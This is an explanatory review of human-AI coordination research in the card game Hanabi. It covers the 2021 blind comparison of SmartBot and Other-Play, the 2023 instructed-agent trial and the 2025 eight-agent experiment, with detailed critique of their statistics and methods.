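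Experts averaged more than 21 points under strict scoring over repeated games with either program, while the experts in the first experiment averaged 17 to 19 in a single game. The groups were different, but part of the gap probably comes from practice with a partner, which a trial with one game per partner cannot measure.

### Telling people the rule

People who play together can agree on a convention first. Hu and Sadigh (2023), in *Language Instructed Reinforcement Learning for Human-AI Coordination*, gave a program a written instruction about how to play and then tested whether reading the same instruction helped people.

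The developers trained one agent to treat a colour hint as a request to play the hinted cards, and another to do the same with number hints. They first asked GPT-3.5, a language model, thousands of yes-or-no questions. Each question contained the agent's instruction and its partner's last move, and asked whether the agent should make a particular move in reply. Reinforcement learning then used the answers as a rough guide, favouring the moves that GPT-3.5 had approved. The guide's influence shrank during training, so it affected which convention the agent adopted but did not determine every move.

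GPT-3.5 had no access to the rules or the cards and took no part in the games. Its answers matched a simple hand-written answer key on every question, so a programmer could have written the guide directly for these two instructions. Using a language model lets someone give the instruction in ordinary words. All the agents started from an Off-Belief Learning agent that plays only on the literal facts, which helped different training runs reach almost the same strategy.

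Ten people each played three strictly scored games in random order. In one, they played with an ordinary learned agent that had no instruction. In another, they played with either the colour agent or the number agent without seeing its instruction. In the remaining game, they played with the other of those two agents after reading its instruction.

| Partner | Average score (standard error) | Games lost on the third misplay | Average of finished games |
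|---|---|---|---|
| Agent without an instruction | 9.8 (3.4) | 5 of 10 | 19.6 |
| Instructed agent, rule hidden | 7.8 (3.2) | 6 of 10 | 19.5 |
| Instructed agent, rule shown | 18.7 (2.2) | 1 of 10 | 20.8 |

The last column follows from the others because a lost game counts as 0. In games that reached the end, people scored about the same in all three conditions. The instruction helped almost entirely by preventing lost games, as one would expect if people were misreading hints. Ten games per condition is very few and the paper names no significance test, but a difference of almost 11 points is large relative to the standard errors.

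The instructed agents were no better than the ordinary one when people did not know the rule, so the gain came from telling people the rule. Hu and Sadigh did not test whether describing the ordinary agent's habits would have helped as much. That agent mixes colour and number hints to mark playable cards, which may be harder to sum up in a sentence, but people might still have done better if they had known this. The trial therefore cannot separate the benefit of training an agent to follow a simple rule from the benefit of explaining an agent's behaviour.

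The ordinary agent scored 24.0 in self-play and 23.8 in cross-play with agents from other runs of the same training, yet people lost half their games with it. Hu and Sadigh treat good cross-play as a precondition for playing well with people, but the results for this baseline show that it is far from sufficient.

People in this trial also rated statements on a seven-point scale, giving 6.0 to the statement that the bot's strategy matched its instruction and 6.2 to the statement that the instruction helped them collaborate. They found the instructed agents easier to understand, more predictable and more trustworthy after reading the rule. The statement about helpfulness is rather leading, though, and most of the people who rated it had just finished a game that went well.

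### Language models as partners

As of October 2026, there appear to be no published trials of people playing Hanabi with a language model as their partner. Recent work pairs language models with programs instead. *A Generalist Hanabi Agent* (2025) reports that language models adapted to the game played poorly and fell short of the best reinforcement-learning agents. The models included GPT-2, from 2019, so the result is weak evidence about current ones. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026) provides records of 1,520 games between language-model agents, with up to five players.

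The *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) tested agents, including one based on the language model DeepSeek-R1, in games with programs that imitate people. According to the paper, validating those imitations ultimately requires games with real people. Fukushima and colleagues paired a rewritten version of the rule-based agent Full with five language-model configurations, including GPT-5.4. Their software differs from standard Hanabi in two rules, and some of the games ended early.

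A trial with people would have to account for hanab.live's public conventions, which a language model may have learned from its training text. If so, the model would probably be a better partner for people who have studied the conventions than for people who have not. People could also agree on a convention with the model in words before the game, which the 2023 experiment suggests would help most.

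No developer seems to have published since 2023 a new trial measuring its agent's scores with people. Siu and colleagues (2025) and *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) both tested people with learned agents, but they used existing kinds of agent and gave much of their attention to ratings.

### What the scores leave out

Developers usually want to know whether a new method improves on an old one, and they choose comparison agents accordingly. Other-Play was compared with a self-play agent, the 2022 agent with a simpler best response, and the instructed agents with agents trained the same way but without an instruction. These comparisons isolate the effect of a method quite well, but they don't show whether people would do better with a good rule-based program. Only the Johns Hopkins contest included one, FireFlower. The agents are also hard to rank across trials,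 because the averages of 15.75, 16.5, 17.2 and 18.7 come from different participants, and the first uses partial scoring while the last two use strict scoring.

Trials that measure scores also tend to hide whether people want to keep playing. In the 2022 paper, Hu and colleagues warn that a badly trained partner can confuse people so much that they quit. Yet their mixed-skill participants received a gift card of $40 or $80 only if they completed the required games, so they had a good reason to stay with a partner they might otherwise have left. The experts were paid for each point, which encouraged them to work around an agent's odd habits. These payments make sense for measuring the best score a pair can reach, but they make the trials less informative about whether people would choose the partner.

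Only the 2023 paper reports what participants thought. Scores are a poor substitute for asking people, since Siu and colleagues found that they only weakly predict how much people like an agent. In a later blind comparison, for example, people scored about as well with the Other-Play agent as with a rule-based partner but strongly preferred the rule-based one.

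## The 2021 blind comparison of a rule-based and a learned partner

Ho Chit Siu, Jaime Peña and six colleagues tested whether people would rather play with a learned agent or a rule-based one. They paired 29 people with both kinds of agent, without saying which was which, and recorded the scores and the participants' opinions. The team, most of whom worked at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a US defence research centre, presented the results at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2021 as *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*. As far as they knew, nobody had compared the two kinds of agent with human partners before, or measured which one people preferred.

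### What the researchers expected

Reinforcement learning had produced programs that beat the best people at Go and other competitive games. The researchers hypothesised that similar methods would produce a partner that scored higher with people than a rule-based agent and that people liked better.

The researchers chose Other-Play as the learned agent, in the version also trained to predict its own cards. It had the best published cross-play score, 22.5 points, and was trained to cooperate with unfamiliar partners. They chose SmartBot as the rule-based agent because it had the highest self-play score among rule-based agents, 23.0, and its code was public. They found no earlier test of SmartBot with people or with unfamiliar programs.

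In a news article from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, Ross Allen, one of the researchers, explained why they expected people to prefer the Other-Play agent. Other-Play agents could play well with programs they had never played with before, so people who were good at the game should also play well with them, and people generally like something better when they do well with it. The inference from programs to people is shaky because the unfamiliar programs in those cross-play tests were also Other-Play agents. The link between doing well with something and liking it is an assumption that the study could test directly.

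### How SmartBot chooses its moves

SmartBot belongs to a family of programs by Arthur O'Dwyer, and the scores of the simpler ones give an idea of how much different rules help. O'Dwyer's notes list average scores in two-player self-play. BlindBot, which plays a random card every turn, averages 1.25 points. SimpleBot hints about playable cards and averages 16.92. ValueBot also warns its partner about valuable cards and averages 19.79. HolmesBot adds inferences, spends lives on uncertain plays, and averages 20.75. SmartBot averages 23.09 and reaches a perfect score in almost 30% of games.

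These are evidently partial scores, since BlindBot would score almost nothing under strict scoring. Bard and colleagues, who used strict scoring, measured 22.99 for SmartBot, so it seems to lose very few games when playing with a copy of itself.

O'Dwyer describes SmartBot's distinctive rule as a preference for playing cards that its partners don't know it knows. To follow it, the program tracks public knowledge, which is everything both players can work out from the hints, the piles and the discards. It also uses what it alone can see, its partner's hand. Suppose the red pile stands at 1 and hints have narrowed one of SmartBot's cards to the red 2 or the red 3. One of the two red 3s is in the discard pile, and SmartBot can see the other in the hand of its partner, Ben, so its own card must be the red 2, which is playable. Ben can't see his own cards, so he doesn't know that SmartBot has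 worked this out, and he might spend a hint to tell it. SmartBot plays the card at once and saves him the hint. It applies the same preference to discards.

SmartBot also has a setting that lets it risk losing a life on uncertain plays. Bard and colleagues found that this setting raises the average score and the share of perfect games in the two-player game.

All this reasoning assumes that SmartBot's partner follows the same policy. If the partner doesn't, SmartBot can draw false conclusions, and Bard and colleagues describe cases where it rules out every possible identity for one of its own cards. When they paired it with their learned ACHA agents, it crashed because ACHA made moves that SmartBot assumed no player would make. After some simple fixes, the pair scored zero. These results made SmartBot look unpromising as a partner for unfamiliar players. People differ from ACHA, though, because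 those who hint at playable cards and expect their partner to act on hints already behave somewhat as SmartBot assumes.

### How the experiment ran

Each session took place over a video call and lasted 1.5 to 2.5 hours. The researchers explained the rules and let the participant play one practice game to get used to the interface. The participant then played three games with one agent and three with the other. The researchers counterbalanced the order of the agents across the 29 participants and referred to them only as the first and second agent.

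After each game, participants rated 12 statements from 1 to 7, in random order. Some were about the game and the participant's own play, such as "I am playing well". Others were about the partner, such as "I feel comfortable playing with this agent" and "I do not trust the agent". After each set of three games, participants filled in the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire about how demanding a task is. The researchers left the results out of the paper to save space. At the end, participants answered eight questions comparing the two agents, including which one they preferred, trusted more and understood better, and which was the better Hanabi player.

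Everyone received a $10 gift card, and the highest scorer received another $50. Most participants therefore had little financial reason to keep working with a partner they disliked, unlike the experts in the 2022 trial, who earned money for every point. The experimenters knew which agent was playing and were on the call throughout, so they could have unintentionally influenced participants. Only a double-blind design would rule this out.

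The researchers analysed the scores and the ratings after each game with mixed-effects models, which estimate the effects of several factors at once: the agent, the participant's self-rated experience, the set of games (first or second) and the game's position within the set. The models also give each participant a separate baseline, so that someone who scores well or rates generously with both agents doesn't distort the comparison. They include interactions between pairs of factors, so the difference between the agents can, for example, grow with experience.

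### Scores

In the model, scores did not differ significantly between the agents (t(158) = 0.374, p = 0.709). Self-rated experience had no significant effect either (p = 0.221). Scores were higher in the second set of games (p = 0.009) and tended to rise within each set (p = 0.061), probably because people were learning to play with their partners.

The researchers first write that the data do not support Other-Play under-performing relative to SmartBot, but in the conclusion they write "achieving similar scores", which is a stronger claim. The p-value of 0.709 means that if the agents were equally good, about 71% of such studies would find a difference at least this large by chance. To show that the agents are about equally good, which this p-value doesn't, researchers would choose the largest difference they consider unimportant, perhaps one point, and check that the whole confidence interval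 for the difference falls within that limit in either direction.

A rough calculation suggests that this study could not have passed such a test. The reported correlations are consistent with 84 games with each agent, three fewer than if all 29 people had played three games with each. Individual scores in the earlier Other-Play trial had a standard deviation of about 5.5 points under partial scoring, so the difference between two averages of 84 games would have a margin of error of about 1.7 points. Strict scoring spreads scores out more, and the margin would be about 3 points, larger than the 2.6 points by which the 2022 agent led human experts. The calculation is too simple because it treats every game as independent, but it gives an idea of how large a difference the study could have missed.

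The figure of 0.374 is also hard to interpret because, in a model with interactions, the estimate for the agent alone is the difference between the agents when the other factors equal zero. Unless the researchers shifted the experience scale so that zero stood for an average participant, the estimate applies to someone with an experience rating of zero, on a scale that ran from 1 to 7. The rating results suggest that they did not shift it. For the statement about feeling comfortable, the agent's own effect appears to favour Other-Play (t = 3.302), while its interaction with experience favours SmartBot (t = −3.561). Participants as a group preferred SmartBot, so an effect favouring Other-Play makes little sense as an average, but it makes sense as an extrapolation to someone with no experience. If the model for scores was set up the same way, its t of 0.374 is weak evidence of how the agents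 compared for the people who took part.

The researchers ranked participants by the gap between their three-game totals with the two agents. Six of the ten participants with the largest gaps scored higher with Other-Play, as did four of the top five. But the largest gap, 57 points out of a possible 75, was in SmartBot's favour. That participant must have averaged at least 19 points a game with SmartBot and at most 6 with Other-Play, and alone shifts the average difference between the agents by about two-thirds of a point per game.

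### Ratings

In the direct comparisons at the end, participants favoured SmartBot on seven of the eight questions. They preferred it, trusted it more, understood it better and felt that it understood them better. They also thought it was more reliable, played better and had a better grasp of the game. Answers were split on the eighth question, about mental workload.

The researchers tested whether the average answer to each question differed from 4, the neutral point. Because running eight tests raises the chance of a false positive, they used the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/8 (0.00625), the next smallest with 0.05/7, and so on, stopping at the first failure. All seven differences passed. They are not independent evidence, though, because participants answered the questions one after another, and someone who had just said that they preferred the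 first agent would probably also call it more reliable. The result is better read as one clear preference that shows up in seven answers.

The ratings after each game were less uniform. On four of the 12 statements, including "I do not trust the agent", neither the agent nor experience made a significant difference. But in the final comparison, people trusted SmartBot more. A direct comparison may be more sensitive, since someone can give two partners the same trust rating of 3 and still trust one a little more. People may also have formed their view of Other-Play gradually, or been confused by the negative wording. The researchers' claim that people preferred SmartBot on nearly every subjective measure fits the final questionnaire much better than the ratings after each game.

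Ratings of "the team is playing well" and "this game went well" correlated weakly with the score (r = 0.275 and 0.280), which accounted for about 8% of the variation in each. Ratings of the agent's play and of the participant's own play did not correlate significantly with the score. This is surprising because partners in Hanabi share a single score, and it suggests that people judged a partner by its individual moves.

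### High scores with the partner people liked less

Three participants reached 24 points in a game with Other-Play, one of them twice. All three still gave the most extreme answer available in SmartBot's favour, so doing well with a partner did not guarantee preferring it. The table also includes the participant with the highest combined total.

| Participant | Self-rated experience | First partner | Total with Other-Play | Total with SmartBot | Preferred partner |
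|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 7 | Other-Play | 57 | 28 | SmartBot (strongest answer) |
| 19 | 7 | SmartBot | 68 | 48 | SmartBot (strongest answer) |
| 20 | 6 | Other-Play | 70 | 35 | SmartBot (strongest answer) |
| 2 | 7 | Other-Play | 68 | 54 | SmartBot (one step below the strongest) |

Participant 20 averaged about 23 points a game with Other-Play and about 12 with SmartBot. Practice can't explain this, because three of the four played with Other-Play first and should have benefited from that experience by the time they played with SmartBot. Only participant 19 played with Other-Play second, so practice may have raised that participant's total of 68.

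These cases are the study's best evidence that people don't always prefer the partner they score higher with, and this evidence doesn't depend on the average scores being equal. However, the researchers picked out the cases after seeing the results, and the analysis appears only in the conference version of the paper, not in the July 2021 preprint. All four people considered themselves very experienced, so the cases can't show whether a beginner would also accept lower scores for a partner they understood. Three games are also few enough for the shuffle to matter a good deal, since a participant might have had easy decks with one agent and hard ones with the other.

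A player could plausibly prefer the partner they did worse with. Someone who reaches 24 points by guessing around a partner's strange moves may feel that the points came in spite of the partner, while a lost game with SmartBot might look like an ordinary misunderstanding, the kind people have with each other. The questionnaires can't confirm this because they had no question about why participants thought a game had gone well or badly.

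### Experts and novices

The ratings differed most when the researchers split participants by experience. Participants had rated the statement "I am experienced in Hanabi" from 1 to 7, and the researchers called the 19 who answered 6 or 7 experts and the other 10 novices. Experts and novices rated SmartBot about the same, but experts rated Other-Play much lower than novices did. Novices rated the two agents similarly.

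The effect appeared on five statements about how well the team was playing, the quality of the teamwork, whether the participant understood the agent's intentions, whether the agent understood the participant's, and how comfortable the participant felt. The gap between experts and novices was 0.75 standard deviations on how well the team was playing and more than one standard deviation, which researchers usually consider large, on the other four.

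The tests behind these figures treat each rating as independent (t(85) between 3.551 and 5.855), but the 87 ratings of Other-Play came from only 29 people, and someone who disliked it after the first game probably still disliked it after the third. In the worst case, each person's three ratings would be identical, leaving 29 independent data points and shrinking the t-values by a little more than √3. The four large differences would still be significant, with p below 0.01, while the one about how well the team was playing would have a p-value of about 0.05. The effect of experience on ratings therefore looks real, even if the published p-values overstate its certainty.

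The expert and novice labels are loose. Someone who answered 5 mildly agreed that they were experienced, but the researchers counted them as a novice. Self-ratings also reflect confidence and familiarity with a particular group's conventions, as well as skill. The researchers acknowledge that it is hard to rate a single Hanabi player objectively, because a player's results depend so much on the partner. They also had more experienced players than they wanted. Because 19 of the 29 participants were counted as experts, the overall preference for SmartBot largely reflects the experts' opinion, and a group of mostly casual players might have shown a weaker preference.

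The researchers explain the experts' dislike using the psychologist Gary Klein's model of recognition-primed decisions. According to Klein, experts under uncertainty usually recognise a situation as a familiar type that suggests what to do, which saves them much of the mental effort of comparing all their options. An experienced Hanabi player, for example, immediately reads a hint on a single new card as "play this". When the partner uses hints differently, these patterns become unreliable, and the expert has to work out each move from scratch or guess. This disrupts novices less because they have learned fewer such patterns.

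As further support, the researchers note that experience correlated significantly with score in SmartBot games (r = 0.247) but not in Other-Play games (r = 0.188, p = 0.087). These results don't establish that expertise helped only with SmartBot, which would fit Klein's model well. The two correlations are nearly the same size, and with 84 games each, the difference between them is far from significant (p is about 0.7). The printed p-value of 0.0023 for SmartBot seems to be a mistake, because a correlation of 0.247 over 84 games gives about 0.023.

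Under Klein's model, experts should also have found Other-Play more tiring, but the final question on workload showed no such difference for the group as a whole. Another explanation is that experts are better at spotting bad moves. A beginner may not notice when a partner discards a card that the team needs, whereas an expert sees it at once and remembers it. Experts may also have shared more of SmartBot's conventions. The three explanations suggest different remedies, since an agent could be familiar and still blunder, or play soundly in an unfamiliar style. A study could distinguish them by asking participants to mark the moves they found confusing and, separately, the moves they thought were mistakes.

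### When low workload means giving up

Participants also reported which agent caused a greater mental workload. According to the researchers, people who reported little effort with Other-Play had often become frustrated and stopped trying to cooperate with it, so a lower workload does not count in the agent's favour here as it normally would. After the agent failed to act on several hints, one participant complained, "I gave him information and he just throws it away." Someone also remarked, "At this point, I don't know what the point is."

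The answers may therefore have split because some people found Other-Play exhausting as they kept trying to understand it, while others found it easy because they had stopped trying. If half the participants answer 2 and half answer 6, the average is 4, and a test against the neutral point shows no difference. The Task Load Index has separate scales for effort and frustration, so its results might have distinguished the two groups.

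A participant who gives up and stops choosing hints carefully will probably score lower, so a partner's score with people depends partly on whether they still want to cooperate with it. Most participants probably didn't give up, since scores rose over the session. Still, this effect makes the scores and ratings less independent than a comparison between them suggests.

The complaint about discarded cards may come from a convention the researchers note in some Other-Play agents, which still use colour hints to mean "discard your fifth card". If a person hints red to get a red card played, a partner following this convention will discard its fifth card instead. The researchers add that people usually agree on conventions before they play and discuss the game afterwards. A person with only three games and no way to talk to the agent would have to work out its habits by watching.

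### One agent for each kind

The study tested one rule-based agent, SmartBot, and one learned agent, trained with Other-Play. The researchers nevertheless present it as a comparison of rule-based and learning-based partners, and conclude that even state-of-the-art learned agents "largely fail to convince humans that they are good teammates". More participants would make it more certain that people prefer SmartBot to this Other-Play agent, but would not show whether that preference extends to other rule-based and learned agents. Comparing the two classes requires several agents from each.

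Besides being made differently, the two agents differ in their connection to human play. SmartBot relies on conventions that people commonly use, while Other-Play learned without data on human games. A learned agent trained on such data, such as the 2022 agent, might share people's conventions as well as SmartBot does. Outer's poor results with people show that hand-written rules don't guarantee a good partner. Another training run of Other-Play might also have produced different habits. The 2025 experiment provides more evidence about learned agents in general because it tested eight agents, including some trained by Off-Belief Learning.

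Later work has sometimes generalized from the agents tested to rule-based agents as a whole. *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates*, which appeared in November 2021, states that people still regard rule-based agents as better teammates, although the evidence available then supported a claim about only one or two agents.

The researchers tested few agents because sessions took up to two and a half hours with an experimenter present, and because several rule-based agents, including Intentional and the 2019 implicature agent, had no readily available code. They suggest using an online platform that runs without an operator to test more people and agents.

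The researchers deliberately used random decks because they thought the earlier Other-Play trial had covered too few situations. They could have kept that variety and still controlled for differences between decks by giving each deck to two participants, one paired with SmartBot and the other with Other-Play.

Hanabi makes partners depend closely on each other and allows them very little communication, and the researchers warn that people may react differently to an AI partner in games without these features. They see a parallel in the video game Dota 2, where people who played alongside OpenAI's learned agents sometimes couldn't follow the agents' style of play even when it was successful. That parallel is based on comments rather than a comparable experiment.

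### The press account

MIT Lincoln Laboratory's article made the findings sound stronger than the paper did. It reported that people "consistently hated playing with their AI teammate" and that all 29 participants stated a clear preference for the rule-based agent. The paper reports only that the group's average answer differed significantly from neutral, which can happen without everyone agreeing. Unanimity would also be somewhat surprising, because the 10 novices rated the two agents similarly after their games.

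The word "hated" does reflect what some participants said. Siu recalls comments such as "I hate working with this thing", and Peña mentions someone who got a headache from the stress of the agent's bad play. Peña also describes a participant who thought SmartBot was "dumb but workable" and felt that Other-Play understood the rules but didn't play like a member of a team. This complaint is more informative than hatred because it separates a partner's competence from its ability to cooperate. But these remarks come from people who felt strongly enough to make them, and the article gives no count of how many did.

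The article's contrast between "the AI" and "the rule-based agent" can also mislead, because both partners were computer programs, and people preferred one of them. The study had no human partners, so it can't show that people dislike playing with computers, or how far below a human partner either agent would have ranked.

In the article, Siu argues from the experts' reaction that if experts reject an AI partner in a game, they will probably do so in real operations. He notes that military users of an AI adviser for missile defence would have decades of experience. The concern about expert users is reasonable, and the paper raises it too. But an adviser that an expert can question is very different from a Hanabi partner that can only hint, play and discard, and the paper itself warns about generalising beyond Hanabi.

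Allen predicts in the article that if the agent could explain a puzzling move after the game, people would find its thinking odd but understandable and would trust it. He expects the results would then "totally change" even if the agent played the same way. Others can test this prediction. In Hu and Sadigh's 2023 trial, reading an agent's rule beforehand helped people, which is somewhat encouraging, but that rule is short enough to state in one sentence. Explaining one of Other-Play's moves might make it understandable, or might confirm to an expert that it was a mistake.

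## The 2025 experiment with 241 people and eight agents

The 2021 comparison tested only one learned agent, so it could not show whether people dislike learned partners in general or just disliked that one. Four of its researchers, Ho Chit Siu, Jaime Peña, Yutai Zhou and Ross Allen, later ran a larger online experiment in which 241 people each played with two of eight agents. In a 2025 preprint, Siu and colleagues report that some of the highest ratings went to learned agents trained by Off-Belief Learning.

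The researchers also looked for ways to help developers predict which agents people will like, since games between programs are easier to run than games with people. They measured each agent in games without people, then checked which measurements went with high ratings.

### Choosing the agents

Siu and colleagues began with a larger pool of programs, paired them with one another, and picked eight that differed widely on the measurements. Testing the whole pool with people would have taken too many games.

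Three of the eight agents are rule-based. RandomBot makes any legal move at random and serves as a lower limit. HolmesBot and SmartBot come from O'Dwyer's family of programs. The other five are learned agents. The researchers included Other-Play because it was known to do well with programs and badly with people. Any-Play, which Allen had helped develop, adds a training reward for diverse play so that the agent learns to cope with many styles of partner. The last three are Off-Belief Learning agents of levels 1, 2 and 4.

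The researchers left out agents that imitate people, such as the 2022 agent trained on Board Game Arena records, because nobody had released them publicly. They also included no rule-based agent that chooses its hints by Grice's maxims, as Intentional does. The experiment therefore can't show how people would have rated either kind compared with the eight agents tested.

### How Off-Belief Learning works

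A Hanabi player has to judge two things about a partner: what the partner's past moves meant, and what the partner will do next. In self-play, both judgements rest on the same habits, so a private code can grow up between the two copies. Off-Belief Learning separates them. The agent interprets every past move as if a fixed player, called π₀, had made it, and expects every future move to come from the player it is learning to be, called π₁. *Off-Belief Learning* defines the value of a move m for a player who has seen the history o as

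Q(m | o) = average of [ r(h, m) + V₁(h, m) ] over hands h drawn from B₀(h | o).

Here h is a hand the player might be holding, and B₀(h | o) is the probability of that hand if π₀ had made all the moves so far. The term r(h, m) is the number of points the move earns immediately, and V₁(h, m) is the number earned afterward if everyone plays as π₁.

At level 1, π₀ chooses its moves at random, regardless of the cards, so they reveal nothing beyond their literal content. If Ben tells Ana on the first turn that one of her cards is red, a level-1 Ana concludes only that the card is red. The card has a 30% chance of being playable, so she would normally wait. But she expects Ben to act sensibly from now on, so she still has a reason to give him useful facts.

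The second half of the method matters because it gives the player a reason to hint. In an older approach, the cognitive hierarchy, a level-1 player responds as well as possible to a partner whose future moves are random too. That player has no reason to give hints, because a random partner wouldn't use them.

The paper illustrates the difference with a game for two players, Alice and Bob. Alice sees whether a hidden pet is a cat or a dog. She can switch on a lamp that Bob can see, give up 5 points to remove a barrier so that Bob can see the pet, or quit and gain 1 point. Bob can then guess the pet, which gains 10 points if he is right and loses 10 if he is wrong, or quit and gain half a point.

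Agents trained by self-play use the lamp as a code and score 10 with their own partner. But about half of the separate training runs settle on the opposite code, and pairs that mix the two codes lose 10. A level-1 Bob treats the lamp as random, so a guess is worth 0 on average and he quits for half a point instead. Alice can therefore expect 0.5 from using the lamp, 1 from quitting and 5 from removing the barrier (10 for the correct guess, minus 5 for the removal). She removes the barrier, and so does every other agent trained the same way. Cognitive-hierarchy agents at level 1 quit.

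Hanabi has far too many possible histories to calculate these values exactly, so the developers approximate them in three steps.

1. π₀ plays many games, and a neural network learns from them to guess a player's hidden hand from what that player has seen.
2. While π₁ plays its own training games, the program draws an imaginary hand from this network at each turn. It then simulates π₁'s move and the partner's reply as though the hand were real.
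3. π₁ learns from the points in the imaginary turn, not from those in the real game.

The imaginary hand prevents private codes. In the real training game, a red hint comes from a partner who is also improving, so it might usually point to a playable card. An agent that learned from real outcomes would pick this up. In the imaginary turn, the red card is playable only as often as it would be after a random hint.

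The developers can repeat the process with the finished agent as the new π₀. A level-2 agent interprets past moves as those of a level-1 player, who shares useful facts and makes sensible moves. If its partner passes up a move that looks good, the level-2 agent infers that the partner can see something wrong with it. A level-3 agent interprets moves as those of a level-2 player, and so on. People also seem to reason about one another only a few levels deep, which the paper gives as one reason to expect the method to suit them.

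The method has exactly one solution for a given π₀ and setting of how strictly the agent prefers the best move. Separate training runs should therefore produce nearly the same agent, and they do. Level 1 averaged 20.92 points in self-play and 20.85 with agents from other runs, and level 4 averaged 24.10 and 23.76. For more than 60% of the cards level 1 played, both the colour and the number were known. For another 28% or so, only the number was known, but the card was safe whatever its colour. Higher levels rely more on what the partner's behaviour implies.

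The developers thought Off-Belief Learning would probably do much better than Other-Play with people, because it had done much better with a program trained to copy human games. The 2025 experiment tested both methods with people.

### Games, ratings and pay

Siu and colleagues recruited people through a research subject pool at MIT and university mailing lists. Participants watched a video and read an explanation of the rules, then answered questions about pictures of game situations. People who got too many wrong could not continue. In all, 245 people finished, but four people's scores were lost because of server faults.

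Each person played four games with one randomly chosen agent and four with another, in the browser and without an experimenter present. Sessions lasted 30 to 90 minutes. The first game in each block was a test game that counted neither for pay nor for the analysis. Participants received a $5 gift card plus $1 for each point of their average score in the other six games, up to $30 in total. This gave them a reason to play as well as they could even with an agent they disliked.

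After each block, participants rated eight statements from 1 to 7. Two concerned how well they and the bot were playing. The researchers added up the other six to get the teamwork rating:

- the bot and I have good teamwork
- I understand the bot's intentions
- the bot understands my intentions
- I trust the bot to do the right thing
- the bot is predictable
- the team would perform well in a future game.

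The paper gives the range of this sum as 0 to 35, but six seven-point answers span 36 steps, so the range is one step too short. More importantly, the sum combines trust, legibility and predictability into a single score, so an agent that is sensible but hard to follow could get the same rating as one that is transparent but rather weak.

At the end, participants compared their two partners directly on seven questions, such as which bot they preferred, trusted more and found easier to work with. During the games, they could click a button labelled "Partner's Last Move was Questionable". The researchers told them that clicking would not change the partner's behaviour, and deliberately gave no examples of a questionable move.

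### Which partners people liked

People rated RandomBot lowest, as expected. Other-Play and Any-Play got low ratings for such strong programs, and SmartBot's ratings were similar to Other-Play's. The three Off-Belief Learning agents were among the highest rated, and they also scored more points with people than Other-Play and Any-Play did.

The researchers conclude that developers can build learned partners that people prefer to rule-based ones, which the 2021 results had left in doubt. One good example is enough to support that conclusion, but it doesn't establish that people generally prefer learned agents, since Other-Play and Any-Play are learned agents too. The rule-based agents were SmartBot, HolmesBot and a program that plays at random, none of which was designed specifically for human partners. The difference between Off-Belief Learning and Other-Play is as striking as any between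 a learned agent and a rule-based one.

One plausible reason people liked the Off-Belief Learning agents is that they are hard to misread. A level-1 agent takes a person's hints literally and gives hints that are useful facts about cards, so nobody has to work out a code first. This would also explain why people liked level 1 better than Other-Play, even though level 1 averages only 21.3 points in self-play and Other-Play averages 23.9. However, the ratings alone can't distinguish this explanation from the simpler one that people liked these agents because they scored more points with them.

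### SmartBot and Other-Play again

People rated SmartBot and Other-Play about the same in 2025, whereas participants in 2021 clearly preferred SmartBot. Siu and colleagues write that the 2025 result "largely supports past literature that found the same relationship", and cite their own 2021 study, which is strange because that study found a clear preference.

The description makes more sense given who took part. In 2021 most participants were experienced players, the only group that rated Other-Play lower after their games. In 2025, only 93 of the 241 participants rated their familiarity with Hanabi at 4 or higher, and many chose 1. If the 2021 pattern holds, a group made up mostly of beginners should rate the two agents about alike. The paper doesn't break the ratings down by familiarity, though it notes that its data would allow this. Such a breakdown could test the explanation, since only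 the 93 more experienced people should favour SmartBot.

The way people were asked may also matter. The preference in *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* was clearest when people compared the two agents directly, whereas participants in the 2025 experiment rated teamwork with each partner separately. Half of these ratings came from people who had played with only one bot and could compare it only with other people, if with anyone.

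The 2025 experiment included direct comparisons, but the paper shows them only as a heat map of summed answers, without a test for any pair of agents. According to the paper, preferences were much the same whichever agent a person met first. There are 28 possible pairs of agents, so an even split would have given each pair fewer than nine people. Some pairs had more, and 16 people met SmartBot first and the level-1 agent second. Other-Play was added late and had the fewest participants, so probably only a handful of people compared it with SmartBot, against 29 in 2021. The direct comparisons therefore can't settle whether the earlier preference has disappeared.

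Ratings described as "comparable" could also still differ. The published slopes and correlations imply that individual teamwork ratings had a standard deviation of about 8 points, and each agent other than RandomBot received roughly 58 ratings. The difference between two agents' averages would then have a margin of error of about 3 points on the 35-point scale, and somewhat more for comparisons with Other-Play. The study could therefore have missed a moderate preference for SmartBot.

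The researchers again used a single copy of each agent, so the result may also depend on which Other-Play run they picked. Without the breakdown by experience, we can conclude little more than that the 2021 preference for SmartBot did not appear in a less experienced group.

### Measuring an agent without people

The measurements fall into three groups. The first consists of self-play and cross-play scores. An agent's inter-algorithm cross-play score is

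X(a) = (1/n) × [ V(a, b₁) + V(a, b₂) + … + V(a, bₙ) ],

where b₁ to bₙ are agents made by other methods. The scores are evidently partial, since RandomBot still averages 1.2 points in self-play.

The second group comes from information theory. Action entropy measures how varied an agent's moves are. In the two-player game there are 20 possible moves: five plays, five discards, five colour hints and five number hints. If the agent makes move m with frequency p(m), its action entropy is

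H = −Σ p(m) ln p(m),

summed over the 20 moves. An agent that discarded its oldest card on every turn would have an entropy of 0, and one that made all 20 moves equally often would have ln 20, or about 3.0. RandomBot reaches 2.91, a little short of the maximum because some of its moves are illegal at times. HolmesBot's 2.56 is equivalent to using about 13 moves equally often. A related measure, action-response entropy, applies the idea to an agent's moves together with its partner's replies.

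Instantaneous coordination measures how much an agent's move tells us about its partner's next one. It is the mutual information between the two moves:

IC = Σ p(m, n) ln [ p(m, n) / ( p(m) p(n) ) ],

where m is the agent's move, n is the partner's reply and p(m, n) is how often they occur together. If the partner replies in the same way whatever the agent does, IC is 0. If the agent hints half the time and discards half the time, and the partner always plays a card after a hint and always discards after a discard, IC is ln 2, or about 0.69. The measure looks only one turn ahead, so it is a poor guide to a hint whose effect comes several turns later.

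The researchers also adapted a measure called context independence. A low value means that an agent's moves depend heavily on the state of the game, which the researchers expected people to like.

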